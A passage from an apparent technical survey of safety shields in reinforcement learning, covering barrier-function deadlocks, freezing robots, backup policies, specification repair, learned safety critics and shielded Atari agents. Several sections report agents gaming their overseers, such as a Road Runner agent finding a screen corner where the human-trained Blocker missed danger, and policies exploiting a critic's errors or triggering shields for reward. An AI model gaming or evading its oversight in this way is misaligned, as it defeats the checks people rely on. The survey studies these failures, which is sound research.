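Reis, Aguiar and Tabuada proved in *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) that one round obstacle is enough to create such a trap. Their simulation used the pillar and the six-to-one weighting of this example, and even a robot that started well off to the side failed to reach the goal. Their controller can relax its goal-seeking condition but not its safety condition, so safety takes priority over progress when the two conflict. Their remedy rotates the goal-seeking function near the obstacle, so the pull towards the goal no longer points straight into the surface. *A Unified Stability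 Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (2025) extends the analysis to safety filters with several barriers and gives a geometric condition for a resting point to be stable.

Other remedies detect a deadlock and then break it. In *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025), every barrier method tested on a task with several vehicles ran into deadlock. The researchers assumed a deadlock when two vehicles kept similar headings for one second, then ran a separate escape controller for another second. In *FORMULA* (2026), robots in formation stalled in front of an intersection until a similar mechanism shifted their targets. The escape commands in *Reachability Barrier Networks* still pass through the safety filter, whereas remedies that loosen the safety constraint could let a deadlock on the boundary end in a violation.

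An agent that trains with the filter may also learn a way around an obstacle. In *Guided by Guardrails* (2025), a filter usually turned a SAC agent away from an obstacle, but the agent never reached the goal. Agents that learned under the filter did reach it, but they drove through the obstacle once the filter was off. A variant that phased the filter out reached the goal sooner and also learned to avoid the obstacle. *DODGER* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting a simulated robot carry out its own actions during training and using the filter's corrections only to guide what it learns.

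### The freezing robot problem

Researchers working on robots in crowds had already encountered this failure. Trautman and Krause (2010) called it the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. When the environment is complex enough, the planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes pointless detours.

Uncertainty can make a robot freeze in a crowd, because its predictions of where each person might walk can widen until they cover the whole room. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that a robot can also freeze when it knows everyone's path exactly. People walking shoulder to shoulder leave no gap, and a planner that treats their paths as fixed doesn't allow for them stepping aside. Evasion can also be dangerous, and in one run the robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

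Trautman tested several planners in 488 runs in a university dining hall. A planner that modelled how people and robots make room for each other did about as well as a human operator at densities near one person per square metre. One that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. More data will not fix this kind of over-conservatism, because it comes from a wrong model. A shield that assumes other agents will act in the worst possible way has the same weakness.

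Some definitions of freezing include robots that are still moving. *Frozone* (2020) includes robots that oscillate indefinitely, and *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) extends the idea to overcautious behaviour, such as a car creeping across an intersection. It cites a threefold drop in performance at densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, below the density at which robots froze completely.

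Return and violation counts do not distinguish a stalled agent from a slow one, so some recent robotics papers count stalls directly. *BubbleCBF* (2026) classifies a run as a deadlock if the robot stays still until the 60-second limit, and as a timeout if it keeps moving without reaching its goal.

Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) measured both freezing and collisions in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*. They trained a robot without a shield in a 3-by-3-metre space with 11 to 16 pedestrians, then tested it with up to 21. The robot froze much less than a standard geometric method. It reached the goal in over 99% of episodes, but reached it without a collision in only 86%.

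### Backup policies that undo progress

A shield that hands control to a backup policy can stall an agent in another way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (2019) introduced a common version of this shield. Like the implicit simplex shield described earlier, it simulates each action before the agent takes it, and it switches to the backup policy if the agent could not safely come to rest afterward.

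At the pillar, a typical backup policy brakes or steers away from the obstacle. The learned policy then heads for the goal again, the shield lets it move until the next step would be unrecoverable, and the backup policy undoes the approach. Training a backup policy does not necessarily help. Oh and colleagues found that their learned safety policy slowed to a stop near obstacles or turned in place until the obstacles were out of sight, although the researchers had not explicitly trained it to stop.

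Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, measure the cost of such a backup policy as recovery regret. In each state s where the backup policy takes over, the loss is

V*(s) − Q*(s, b)

where V*(s) is the best return achievable from s, and Q*(s, b) is the best return achievable after first taking the backup action b. Recovery regret is the average loss over the states the agent visits, counting states with no takeover as zero.

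Their method keeps the backup policy as a safety test but replaces its actions where possible. A planner looks for a sequence of n actions that stays within recoverable states and maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

The last term is the agent's estimate of the return beyond the planning horizon. The planner can therefore choose to steer round the pillar. The agent learns from these planned actions, which improves its estimates and, in turn, later plans. If the planner finds no plan, the ordinary backup policy acts.

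Banerjee and colleagues compared the two versions on 13 tasks with five random seeds each and a planning horizon of five steps. In the gate tasks, the goal lies inside one or two rotating circular walls with small openings. The table shows six of the 13 tasks.

| Task | Interventions per episode, ordinary backup | Interventions per episode, planner | Return, ordinary backup | Return, planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
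| Moving obstacles, free acceleration | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| One gate, free acceleration | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two thick gates, free acceleration | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Moving obstacles, two-wheeled robot | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Two thick gates, two-wheeled robot | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |
| Second fixed-obstacle task | 0 | 0 | −1.8 | 20.2 |

The paper gives averages of 124.1 and 24.7 interventions per episode over the eight tasks with moving objects, but its table gives averages of about 90 and 21, which match the 76% reduction stated in its introduction.

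In the third row, the ordinary backup policy kept pushing the agent back out of the first gate, and most agents could not get through it by the end of training. In many of these tasks, interventions became more frequent as training went on. The agent explored less and headed more directly for the goal, so it ran into the same obstacle more often. With the planner, interventions fell steadily in the two-gate tasks.

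Intervention counts can miss a stall, as the last row shows. Neither agent triggered the shield, but the one with the ordinary backup policy earned almost no reward, presumably because it had learned to keep away from the obstacle and therefore from the goal. Agents can also learn this without a shield. CPO, Lagrangian PPO and TD3 earned negative returns in all eight tasks with moving objects, which Banerjee and colleagues attribute to harsh penalties that taught the agents to avoid both the obstacles and the goal. The unshielded agent in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stayed near its starting point on a frozen lake, while the shielded one finished.

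Planning requires an exact model of a deterministic environment. It also took 0.4 seconds per step whenever the shield intervened, which is too slow for a fast robot unless the code is made faster. Banerjee and colleagues prove that, given unlimited search, recovery regret shrinks in proportion to γⁿ as the horizon n grows. But with γ at 0.99, γ⁵ is still 0.95, so the theorem guarantees little at the five-step horizon they used, and their experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

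A well-chosen recovery cannot help much if the backup policy can guarantee safety from only a few states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) compares both methods on a cart-balancing task called cartpole2. The planner raised return from 43.2 to 65.1, and neither version had a violation. But CPO earned 152.0 with a safety probability of 98%, the level the paper's own shield was designed to guarantee. That shield earned only 30.7. According to the paper, the shield's performance depends critically on the backup controller and on the size of the region that controller can keep safe.

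### Repairing a specification during operation

A shield can also fail because the environment breaks an assumption in the shield's specification. The specification lists these assumptions and the guarantees the shield must uphold while they hold. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) tested a shield that changes its specification when the environment breaks an assumption.

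Their first example is a mine pump. The pump must run after the water rises above a set level, and it must stay off after a methane reading, because it could cause an explosion. The designers assume that high water and methane never coincide. If they do, no action satisfies both rules, and the original shield's behaviour is undefined. The repair has four steps:

1. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they fit what has happened. Here it drops the assumption that high water and methane never coincide.
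2. A synthesis tool checks whether any strategy can still meet all the guarantees.
3. If none can, the tool shows how the environment could force a failure, and the learning program uses this to weaken the guarantees.
4. The tool builds a new shield from the repaired specification.

The repaired rule requires pumping after high water only if there is no methane. This gives the agent a permitted action again but does not restore the original protection against flooding. In the simulated mine, methane lasts four steps on average, and heavy inflow adds 2 units of water per step. The water could therefore rise from the alarm level of 10 to the maximum of 18 during an average methane episode, while the repaired shield keeps the pump off.

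Georgescu and colleagues also require that high water always eventually clears. No shield can guarantee this if methane might last forever, so they assume that methane always eventually clears for at least two steps in a row. The system can warn that this has not happened for a long time, but no finite record can prove the assumption false.

The agents trained with deep Q-learning (DQN) for 200,000 steps, using 10 random seeds, in a mine where high water and methane never coincided. They were then tested in a mine where the two could coincide. Success means obeying the repaired rules.

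| Controller | Test return | Success | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% | None |
| DQN, no shield | −672 | 0% | None |
| DQN, original shield that steps aside in deadlock | −747 | 0% | 40% |
| DQN, shield repaired during operation | −765 | 100% | 19% |

The perfect success rate is unsurprising because the repaired shield enforces the same rules that define success, so the returns are more informative. The agent with the repaired shield earned much higher returns than the fixed controller, which cannot take advantage of cheap electricity, and only slightly lower returns than the agent whose shield let it break the rules.

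The second example tests the shield on a modified version of Seaquest, in which the submarine's oxygen use doubles from one unit per step to two once 48 units remain. The shield still assumes one unit per step. Suppose the submarine is 60 units deep and rises 4 units per step, so it needs 15 steps to surface. The shield might let it wait until only 16 units of oxygen remain. At the doubled rate, 16 units last only 8 steps, so the submarine runs out about halfway up.

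At the faster rate, the submarine can also no longer reach some divers safely, because a full tank of 64 units lasts 40 steps and a trip to the maximum depth of 92 and back takes 46. The repair therefore keeps the oxygen rule and drops the goals of reaching those divers. These results are for PPO after 10 million steps, with five seeds rather than 10.

| Training | Training return | Test return | Tests without running out of oxygen |
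|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 142 | 0 | 0% |
| Crude shield, oxygen level only | 377 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Original shield, oxygen and depth | 224 | 0 | 0% |
| Shield repaired in advance | 262 | 76 | 100% |
| Shield repaired during operation | 225 | 59 | 100% |
| CPO, no shield | 20 | 20 | 100% |

Repair kept the agent safe, but return fell by about three-quarters in the harder test. CPO also stayed safe, by learning a policy that scored almost nothing.

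All the shields sped up learning, even the crude one, which ignores how deep the submarine is. Without a shield, the submarine ran out of oxygen in 81% of training episodes, so even a rough rule prevented most early failures and gave the agent longer episodes to learn from. In the earlier Seaquest study by Alshiekh and colleagues, a similar shield made no difference to the score. The faster oxygen loss probably explains the difference, because it made running out of oxygen far more common. Georgescu and colleagues do not explain why the crude shield earned the most. Its rule depends on a single number, so the agent may find its interventions easier to predict.

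In the mine pump task, the effect of a shield also depended on which rule it enforced. Shields that enforced pumping after high water raised the training return from −883 to between −816 and −807, while one that enforced only the methane rule barely changed it, at −882. High water carries a penalty, so the pumping rule helps the agent earn more reward as well as stay safe.

### Blocking poor actions as well as unsafe ones

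A designer might deliberately add rules that can guide an agent towards reward. *Safety through Permissibility* (Politowicz, Mazumder and Liu, 2024) blocks unsafe actions and any action that cannot be part of an optimal solution. Its shield needs no model of the environment, but a person has to write the rules, and the method covers only deterministic problems.

| Task | What the shield blocks | Episodes to learn, with shield | Episodes to learn, without shield |
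|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Pushing the cart the wrong way once the pole leans over 3° and is still falling | 200 | More than 500 |
| Lane keeping | Steering outwards when over halfway from the centre to the edge | 40 | Struggled to find a solution |
| FlappyBird | Flapping above the gap between pipes, or not flapping below it | 1,550 | 1,750 |

These rules contain much of the solution. CartPole has only two actions, so blocking one forces the other, and balancing the pole mostly requires pushing the cart towards the side on which the pole is falling. The gain was smallest in FlappyBird, although 200 fewer episodes still saved more than 20 hours of computing.

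Politowicz and colleagues also report that agents with a conventional precomputed shield used it as a "crutch". In FlappyBird, the shield kept an agent from taking unsafe actions, but the agent never learned to play. The comparison is not entirely fair to conventional shields, because this one credited rewards to the agent's original choice instead of the action the shield carried out. Könighofer and colleagues warn against this error.

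A shield's extra restrictions leave the best achievable return unchanged if they allow at least one optimal policy at every step. For example, a task might have four possible actions at each of 10 steps, with only one sequence earning a reward. A random agent finds that sequence about once in a million episodes (4¹⁰). If a shield rules out two wrong actions at every step, the agent finds it about once in a thousand (2¹⁰). If the shield also blocks the right action at a single step, the agent can never find the sequence.

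Whether a rule is harmless therefore depends on the reward as well as the environment. In the lane-keeping task, the car loses 200 points for leaving the road and gains nothing for speed, so a policy that stays near the centre is optimal. If the task rewarded fast laps, the best line through a bend would probably run close to the edge, and the same rule could block it.

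## Learned safety critics and recovery policies on simulated and real robots

Politowicz and colleagues' rules work because a person can state the danger in advance. For a robot that works from camera images, nobody can list the dangerous states, and counting outcomes is also impractical. Engineers can instead train a safety critic, usually a neural network, to estimate from experience how likely an action is to lead to a violation. The main designs date from 2020 and 2021, and later work mostly tries to make their risk estimates more reliable.

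### How a safety critic learns from failures

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train their critic to satisfy this equation for every recorded step:

Q(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ · E[ Q(s′, a′) ]

Here c is 1 if the state s violates the safety rule and 0 otherwise, and E[ Q(s′, a′) ] is the average estimate for the next state and action. The discount factor γ is separate from the one for rewards. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared difference between the two sides, so a violation first raises the estimate for the step just before it, then for the step before that, and so on.

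If γ is 1, Q is the probability of a violation at any later time. If γ is smaller, a violation that is certain to happen in n steps gives a Q of γⁿ. In the simplest navigation task, γ was 0.8 and the shield blocked actions with an estimated Q above 0.3. It would therefore block an action certain to cause a crash in five steps (Q = 0.33) but allow one certain to cause a crash in six (Q = 0.26). In a maze task, with γ at 0.5 and a threshold of 0.15, the shield would block an action certain to cause a crash only if the crash was at most two steps away. The threshold therefore has no fixed meaning as a probability, and comparing thresholds between studies requires knowing γ.

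Unlike Pranger and Könighofer's formula, this critic estimates risk under the agent's current behaviour, including any intervention by the shield. Its risk estimate for the same action can therefore be high early in training and low later.

A safety critic needs failures in its training data. If no recorded step is a failure (c = 1), an estimate of zero everywhere fits the data perfectly and the shield blocks nothing. The shield can therefore reduce violations during training but not eliminate them, unless someone supplies examples of failures beforehand.

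### Separate policies for the task and for recovery

Before training, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected examples of violations by steering the agent into obstacles on purpose, or by adding noise to an arm's movements near blocks it might topple. Depending on the simulated task, this produced 8,000 to 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 to 3,466 contained a violating state.

The method then uses a task policy, which maximises reward and ignores safety, and a recovery policy, which minimises the critic's estimate. The recovery policy takes over whenever the critic's estimate for the task policy's proposed action is above the threshold. The researchers tested a recovery policy that learns its actions directly and one that plans them with a learned model of the dynamics. The task policy, recovery policy and critic all keep learning during training.

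When the recovery policy acts, the task policy still learns as if the action it proposed had produced the outcome. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task. Krasowski and colleagues likewise found that recording the executed action hurt learning when a shield replaced actions.

The six simulated tasks covered navigation, a maze with camera images, and lifting a block without toppling its neighbours. The comparison included five other safe learning methods, four of which received the same critic, trained beforehand on the same failures. Three of those four used the critic only to penalise risky behaviour, so the comparison partly separates the benefit of the critic's information from the benefit of intervening. These methods completed about as many tasks as Recovery RL but usually with many more violations. In the block-lifting task, Recovery RL had the most successes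 and the fewest violations with planned recovery, but did much worse with directly learned recovery. It also had fewer successes than the best alternative when the researchers added a moving obstacle.

Their headline result, a 2- to 20-fold advantage in simulation, is a ratio:

(successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

Both counts run from the start of training, and the added 1 avoids division by zero. These invented counts show how much the ratio can hide:

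| Successes | Violations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 |
| 30 | 0 | 31 |
| 300 | 9 | 30.1 |

The ratio gives an agent that never moves the same score as one that succeeds 100 times and crashes 100 times. A first violation halves an agent's score, so one lucky run without violations can raise an average considerably. The ratio also leaves out violations in the data collected beforehand. This is fair when comparing methods that share the data, but it favors all of them over an agent that starts without any.

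The learning curves for reward need similar care because they leave out episodes with violations. They show that in the remaining episodes, Recovery RL found better solutions sooner in every simulated task except the one with the moving obstacle.

In the block-lifting task, training on recorded failures beforehand mattered more than continued learning. Performance fell sharply without this training, but much less when the critic and recovery policy stopped updating afterwards. The agent needed only 1,000 of the 20,000 recorded steps to do well, which would include about 18 violating states if failures were as frequent as in the full dataset.

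### Two methods with guarantees

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) let the agent gather its own failures and trained the critic to overestimate risk. An extra training term raises the risk estimates for actions the current policy would choose and lowers them for actions already in the data, so unfamiliar actions look more dangerous than familiar ones. If an action's estimated risk exceeds a threshold, the agent draws another from its policy, up to 100 times. If none falls within the threshold, it takes the least risky one.

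They prove that, with high probability, the failure rate after each policy update is at most

χ + ζ − Δ / (1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · m / (1 − γ)²

where χ is the permitted failure rate, ζ the sampling error, Δ the average overestimate, δ the limit on how far one update may change the policy, and m the largest average change in risk that the new policy causes in any state. With their settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the last term is about 1,400m. To cancel it in the worst case they consider, where m is 2, Δ would have to be at least 28, although the risk estimates themselves cannot exceed 1. The bound explains why overestimating helps, but it does not certify the agents in the experiments.

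A companion result shows that the gap between the agent's return and the best return has two parts. The first shrinks in proportion to 1/T after T updates, as the gap does without the constraint. The second depends on the penalty weights and also shrinks if their sum stays bounded.

In five simulated tasks with four seeds each, the method's measured return matched or exceeded that of every alternative, including an unconstrained agent. It had up to 50% fewer failures during training than earlier safe methods. Constrained policy optimization also reached a near-zero failure rate, but much later.

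*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* measures risk relative to a backup policy. Its algorithm, SAILR, intervenes when

Q(s, a) − Q(s, b) > η

where b is the backup policy's action. Suppose the agent has slid into a state where every action, including the backup's, carries a risk of about 60%. A shield with a fixed threshold of 30% would block them all, to no purpose. SAILR leaves the agent free to act unless its choice is clearly worse than the backup's. After an intervention the backup policy takes over, and the agent's own record of the episode ends there with a penalty.

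The return lost, compared with any chosen policy, is at most

2P / (1 − γ) + ε

where P is the discounted probability that the chosen policy would trigger the shield, and ε is the learning algorithm's own shortfall. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the highest conceivable return is 1 / (1 − γ). If the best policy would trigger the shield with probability 10%, the shield costs at most 20% of that maximum. Above 50%, the bound excludes nothing.

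A matching bound limits the failure rate after the shield is removed to roughly the sum of the backup policy's estimated risk, η / (1 − γ), and some error terms. One version of the experiment used η = 0.08 and γ = 0.99, which makes η / (1 − γ) equal to 8. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the bound is uninformative for that version. Only the versions with η = 0 could get a useful guarantee.

The measured results were better than the bounds guarantee. The researchers removed the shield and tested the policies alone. On a simulated point robot that earns reward for circling fast inside a narrow corridor, all three versions of SAILR had higher returns and fewer violations than three constrained learning methods. On a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, SAILR had about the same returns as constrained policy optimization and orders of magnitude fewer violations in training.

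One half-cheetah shield allowed no violations during training, but the policy trained with it was consistently unsafe once the shield was removed. The shield looked only one step ahead, so the agent could probably reach states where every action triggered it. Triggering the shield can then be the best policy. If the agent earns 1 for a step that leads to an unavoidable intervention and then loses 0.1, the penalty in this task, it still gains 0.9 overall. Without the shield, the same behavior leads to a real failure. Shields that planned 16 steps ahead avoided this problem.

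### Shields that start with no prior knowledge

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments via Adaptive Shielding*, start without recorded failures, a backup policy or a model. Their shield, ADVICE, compares each action with past cases:

1. The agent trains without protection for 1,000 episodes. The program stores steps that ended in a collision as unsafe examples, and steps that began an episode or reached a goal as safe ones.
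2. A neural network learns to place similar examples close together and to keep safe and unsafe ones apart.
3. For each new action, the shield finds the five nearest examples and allows the action if at least K of them are safe. K starts at 4 and can vary from 3 to 5.
4. If the action fails, the shield tries a grid of alternatives and picks the one with the highest expected reward among those that pass. If none passes, the original action goes ahead.

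The shield adjusts K by comparing the failure rate over the last three episodes with the rate over the last 25. It becomes stricter if the recent rate is more than one standard deviation above the longer-term rate, and more lenient if it is more than one standard deviation below. Under the published formula, the shield can become more lenient only when more than half of the last 25 episodes ended in a violation. Once it works reasonably well, it can therefore only get stricter, which may add to its caution.

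In simulated driving and navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, with five runs each, ADVICE had about half as many violations as the alternatives. It reached goals about as often but earned less reward, because its agents took longer routes around obstacles. When the researchers doubled the episode length to 2,000 steps, its reward was very similar to that of the other methods. Longer episodes had also helped the rover in Carr and colleagues' experiments.

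The main comparison covers episodes 1,000 to 2,000, after the unprotected phase. If an agent would otherwise fail equally often in the first and second 1,000 episodes, halving failures in the second 1,000 reduces the total by only a quarter. Reusing a trained shield avoids most of the failures in the unprotected phase. A shield trained in one obstacle course cut violations by more than half over 1,000 episodes in a similar one.

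*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) measures more clearly how much safety is lost when the critic is learned during training. Its agents choose options, or courses of action lasting several steps, on a map with a military zone and a school to avoid during school hours. Agents with a critic trained beforehand committed almost no violations. Those that learned the critic from scratch committed 87% fewer violations than an unshielded agent and 83% fewer than a Lagrangian one, over 10 seeds. The shielded agents also learned an optimal policy quickly, so the critic did not reduce return here.

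In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) train several critics to predict whether a four-legged robot will stay upright over a fixed number of future steps, and base the shield on the more pessimistic estimates. The shield makes the smallest correction that improves predicted safety, and an extra training term trains the policy to account for this correction. In simulation, the method reduced falls under pushes, noisy motors and changes of terrain, while returns stayed competitive.

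### Underestimating and overestimating risk

A critic that underestimates risk allows failures, but each failure adds data that helps correct the estimate. An overestimate of risk can last much longer because the agent collects no data on blocked actions, a problem that robust interval shields share. Policies can also learn to exploit a critic's errors, because training favours any rewarding action that the critic wrongly rates as safe.

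Making a shield deliberately cautious can improve return as well as safety when the shield would otherwise underestimate risk. In one SAILR test, the shield's model gave the point robot half its true mass, so the predicted braking was twice as strong as the real braking. Violations accumulated during training, and the final policy was less safe and earned a lower return. The researchers then made the shield assign a partial cost whenever the robot was within half a unit of the boundary. With the same wrong model, violations fell sharply and training became stable.

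A conservative critic is trained to overestimate danger relative to its data, but it can still underestimate the true danger if the data contain few failures. Bethell and colleagues tested the method of Bharadhwaj and colleagues and found that it reduced violations only slightly, because it greatly underestimated the danger when collisions were its only safety signal. In the SAILR comparison, a version of this method had many more training violations than SAILR did.

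Too much caution has its own limit. Bharadhwaj and colleagues warn that with an extreme overestimate no action would pass, and the agent would stop acting altogether. Within a more ordinary range, the exact amount mattered little, since changing the weight of their extra term from 0.05 to 5 gave nearly the same performance. Three studies varied how strictly they treated risk:

| Method | Change | Effect on safety | Effect on return |
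|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative critic | Lower permitted failure rate | Fewer training failures | Slower learning |
| Recovery RL, block lifting | Range of thresholds, γ fixed | Few violations throughout | Task success maintained |
| SAILR, half-cheetah | Larger penalty for interventions | Safer after the shield's removal | Lower |

Even when the permitted failure rate was zero, the agent failed quite a few times early in training, before the conservative critic's estimates were accurate. The failure rate generally dropped below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

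Recovery RL's failures also show that an accurate warning does not always prevent a violation. The table gives the share of violations that happened while the recovery policy was already in control.

| Simulated task | Recovery learned directly | Recovery planned with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from camera images | 72% | 58% |
| Block lifting | 95% | 98% |
| Block lifting, moving obstacle | 55% | 27% |

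In ordinary block lifting, the critic raised an alarm before nearly every violation, but either the alarm came too late or the recovery policy could not prevent the violation. With a moving obstacle and planned recovery, nearly three-quarters of violations came without any alarm. A stricter threshold might help with late or missing alarms, but not with poor choices by the recovery policy. Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest that the robot could call a human supervisor instead when recovery is hard to learn.

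### Learning on physical robots

Few studies train a shielded agent on a real machine. The Crazyflie drone and the humanoid robot described earlier learned in simulation before running on hardware. Thananjeyan and colleagues trained directly on a da Vinci surgical robot adapted for research. Its arms are expensive and delicate, and its cables make its movements imprecise. The robot had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, using only images from an overhead camera.

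In three runs of each method, Recovery RL generally had more successes and fewer violations than either an unconstrained agent or a Lagrangian one. Its success-to-violation ratio was about three times that of the next best method. The unconstrained agent never made progress from the harder of the two starting positions. Recovery RL also did better in a second task, where the robot had to keep out of an invisible zone in the middle of the workspace.

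The result depended on 6,000 recorded steps, 649 of which contained a violating state. The data came from steering the instrument towards the nearest obstacle, which is acceptable when contact is light but not when one collision would wreck the robot. No violation during training happened while the recovery policy was in control, so each came from an action that the critic had rated as safe enough. On the real robot, a better critic would therefore have helped more than a better recovery policy. The simulated maze also had a larger share of missed dangers when the agent worked from images.

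*Safe Learning in the Real World via Adaptive Shielding with Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Lu et al., 2025) avoids the need to collect failures by starting from an approximate model of the robot's motion. Its shield uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method for computing the states from which a system can still avoid failure. The shield measures how far the real robot departs from the model and becomes more conservative where the mismatch affects safety. With this shield, a small wheeled robot, the Turtlebot 2, learned in the real world with minimal human intervention. The approach suits wheeled robots because their motion is easy to model roughly, whereas contact between a gripper and a stack of blocks is much harder to model in advance.

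## Atari games

Atari games were made for the Atari 2600, an early home console, and now run in an emulator, a program that imitates it. Agents play them from images, as many robots work from images, but failing in a game does no damage. Researchers can therefore let an unshielded agent fail thousands of times and count how many failures a shield prevents.

### Images, hidden rules and hand-written properties

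The grid-world shields relied on a model small enough for software to compute the risk of every action. The state of an Atari game consists of 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers. The memory alone can hold about 10³⁰⁸ combinations of values, and no compact model describes how these values change during play. The agent receives frames of 210 by 160 pixels rather than the contents of memory, and one frame can correspond to many states.

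Someone also has to define a violation for each game. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2021) wrote 43 safety properties for 30 games (31 by the count in their introduction). The emulator reports the number of lives, so a program can easily check a rule against losing one. Other rules require image processing. In the shooting game Assault, the player can lose a life by overheating the gun or by being shot, and only a coloured bar on the screen shows which happened.

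### A person who blocks actions, then a classifier

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) used human judgement instead of a model. A person watched a new agent play a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours and blocked any proposed action that would cause a "catastrophe". The agent received a penalty each time. The researchers then trained a neural network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours of training, at full speed.

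A player could avert each of the chosen catastrophes at the last moment, so the overseer did not need to be good at the game.

| Game | Catastrophe | What the Blocker does | Catastrophes under the Blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | Moves the paddle up | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting one's own defensive barriers | Keeps the move but removes the shot | None |
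| Road Runner | Dying on the first level | Makes the agent choose again | One per 10,000 frames |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, they died about once every 200 frames, and the Blocker reduced this rate by a factor of 50.

The paper plots scores but does not list them. The agents with a Blocker improved faster and scored much better overall than agents that received penalties for catastrophes but were free to cause them. This comparison is biased towards blocking in two of the games. In Road Runner, the plotted rewards include very large penalties for dying, so part of the gap reflects deaths rather than skill. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty was too weak to outweigh the points an agent could earn.

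Penalties also failed to eliminate catastrophes in Pong, even though the penalty was larger than the highest possible return. Saunders and colleagues attributed this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it has learned as it continues to train. Even after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten, and it attempted about one catastrophe per 100 episodes. The rate fell to 0.3 per 100 when the researchers stopped the agent's learning, and to zero when they also removed randomness from its choices. An agent that keeps learning may therefore need its shield permanently, even if it seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes.

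The Pong Blocker also worked with other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes. In Road Runner, an agent that dies at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It went to the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not detect the danger, and waited for its pursuer. It then died almost as often as an agent with no oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the Blocker's training labels, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

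### The cost in human hours

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

time = (seconds per label) × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed)

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The second factor, the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, was small only because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, the number rose to about 100,000, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, an exploration game, a person would have to watch for an estimated year or more before the agent had reached all the ledges it could fall from.

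Blocking can slow the collection of examples. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After the overseer had blocked and penalised its shots at the left barrier, the agent stayed to the left of that barrier and for many episodes never went under the other two. It had learned to avoid a whole area where only one action was forbidden. The researchers estimated that labelling would take 70 hours under these conditions. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

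### Looking ahead in the emulator

Giacobbe and colleagues first checked whether agents that play well already follow sensible safety rules. They tested seven trained agents on all 43 safety properties, with 30 runs per test, and counted a property as satisfied only if no run violated it. The agents passed 72 of the 301 tests. All seven violated 24 of the properties, including the rule against overheating the gun in Assault, and only four properties held for all seven.

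The shield tries out actions in the emulator before the agent takes them. It first checks whether the agent's plan leads to a violation within five steps. If so, it searches for the agent's highest-rated action that can start a safe five-step path. If no such path exists, the agent takes its original action. With 18 possible actions, the shield may have to check up to 18⁵ (about 1.9 million) paths, though it usually finds a safe one much sooner.

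The researchers added this shield to two trained agents, DQN and IQN, a later relative of DQN. It eliminated violations of every "shallow" property, meaning one that a player can still satisfy by acting within the last 10 frames. It also fixed violations of some harder properties that the agents already satisfied in most runs. But with or without the shield, DQN violated 26 properties in every run and IQN violated 21. In Bowling, for example, the player releases the ball hundreds of frames before it misses the pins, so looking five steps ahead doesn't help.

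Shielded agents scored only marginally higher on average. Among the unshielded agents, safety and score were clearly correlated (r = 0.69), but this does not mean that preventing violations raises the score, because a skilled player tends to do well on both. Adding a shield without changing the agent's skill is a better test, and it had little effect on the score.

Neither agent trained with the shield, so these results don't measure its effect on sample efficiency. Training with it would be impractical because the search is too slow to run over millions of steps.

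### Imagining the future in a learned model

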